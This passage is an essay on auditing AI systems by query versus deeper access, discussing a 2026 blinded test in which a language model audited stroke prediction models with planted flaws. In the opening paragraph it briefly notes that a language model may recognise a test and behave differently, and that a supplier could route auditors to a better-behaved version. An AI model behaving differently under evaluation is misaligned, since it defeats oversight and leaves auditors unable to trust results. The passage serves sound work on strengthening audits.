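Cen and Alur argue in *AI Auditing and the Access Question* that audits by query suit AI well because they are cheap to repeat, work before launch and reveal no trade secrets. They also write that the results are guaranteed to match how the AI would behave in practice. That claim is too strong, because a supplier could recognise the auditor's account and send her queries to a better-behaved version of the model, and a language model may itself recognise a test and behave differently. Cen and Alur accept that queries can't reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. *From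 Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats the ability to query a system as the minimum that an informative audit needs.

A blinded test from November 2026 shows how much an auditor can find by querying a model. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models on the records of a large international stroke trial to predict death or disability, then made 24 flawed copies. Some copies predicted too low a risk for one group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and others had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary point, such as a particular blood pressure. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, audited each of the 32 models three times. It could send in invented patients and see the predictions but not look inside the models. It wasn't told that anyone had planted flaws, though its instructions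 named the three kinds of problem to look for.

| | Language model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 69 of 72 runs | 24 of 24 flaws, by a purpose-written script |
| Reported problems that failed a check | 655 of 1,089 | 0 of 45, by the same script |
| Unexpected relationships that held in later patients | 68 of 601 | 20 of 348 random pairs |

The three runs on each model always agreed, so the 69 successes come from finding 23 of the 24 flaws. Counting each flaw once, Liu and Yang put the true success rate between 80% and 99%. The missed flaw was the smallest of the reversed risk factors.

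The language model also reported many other problems, and 60% of those that could be checked failed the check. Most of the failed reports described real features of the audited models that were too small to count. Of all checkable reports, 15% described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model. The language model also reported problems in 21 of 24 audits of models without a planted flaw. Checking such a list could take an auditor days, although the planted flaw came first in 68 of the 69 successful audits. A program can check each report by sending more queries, so a person needs to read only the reports that pass.

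The script did better, but its programmers knew which flaws to look for and gave it a list of known risk factors. Its reports also used nearly the same measures as the check, so they were almost certain to pass it. Neither result shows what an auditor would find if nobody had named the kinds of flaw beforehand.

Queries were much less useful for learning about patients. In the unflawed models, the language model listed 601 relationships that doctors would not expect. Only 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen relationships. A conventional statistical search produced a shorter list, of which 28% held. Once Liu and Yang had checked both lists against the training data, the rates were about equal, at 33% and 30%. An accurate description of a model includes the noise the model has learned, so a hospital should test any surprising relationship on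 new patients before acting on it.

The stroke models also support Rudin's case. A plain logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about the patient, was at least as accurate as the neural networks. Its AUC was 0.794, and theirs were 0.791 or less. A hospital choosing among these models would not have needed an opaque one.

### What more access would add

Casper and colleagues think that querying a model is not enough to audit it rigorously. They are mainly concerned with large, general models. An auditor with access to such a model's inner workings can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model towards a failure, so she doesn't have to search by guessing. She can also study the parts of the model that produce a bad answer, and train the model a little further to find out whether it has dangerous abilities that it doesn't normally display.

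Access to the networks' internals added almost nothing in the stroke test. For the two neural networks where Liu and Yang tried it, the language model's description explained 95.1% of the variation in the predictions with that access and 94.7% with queries alone. But those networks were small, with 25 inputs, and a computer can explore a model of that size thoroughly through queries. The result is weak evidence about a language model that accepts any text, because it has far more possible inputs to search.

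Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see information from outside the model, such as its training data, documentation and the developers' test results. This may be the most useful kind of access for a public body, and it takes less technical skill to use. An auditor who learned that every patient in the pneumonia data had already received hospital care could have suspected the asthma problem without seeing the model. The American health software that predicted cost instead of need had a similar fault, which its documentation could have revealed.

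Suppliers often refuse such access. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* describes how trade secrets limit the information people can obtain under both the GDPR and America's freedom of information law, even when the algorithm is simple enough to understand. Barcelona's job agency could not learn how its supplier's platform ranked candidates.

Kroll regards this kind of opacity as a choice by the people who control a system, and he doesn't think complexity excuses it. Aircraft are complicated too, but their makers have to show that they are safe. He would call it malpractice for a firm to apply machine learning to data without asking what the result should measure or how it could fail, and he would not accept that the system is simply a mystery.

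He is right about secrecy, since a supplier can hand over documents whenever it chooses. Complexity is harder to remove. Anthropic had full access to the model that sent Philadelphia's police a false tip, yet it took 72 days to find out about it. But a ministry chooses whether to use such a model for a given task, and it has the most influence over the supplier before it signs the contract. It can then demand the training documents, a stored copy of each version, and the right to send unlimited queries through accounts that the supplier can't tell from ordinary ones.
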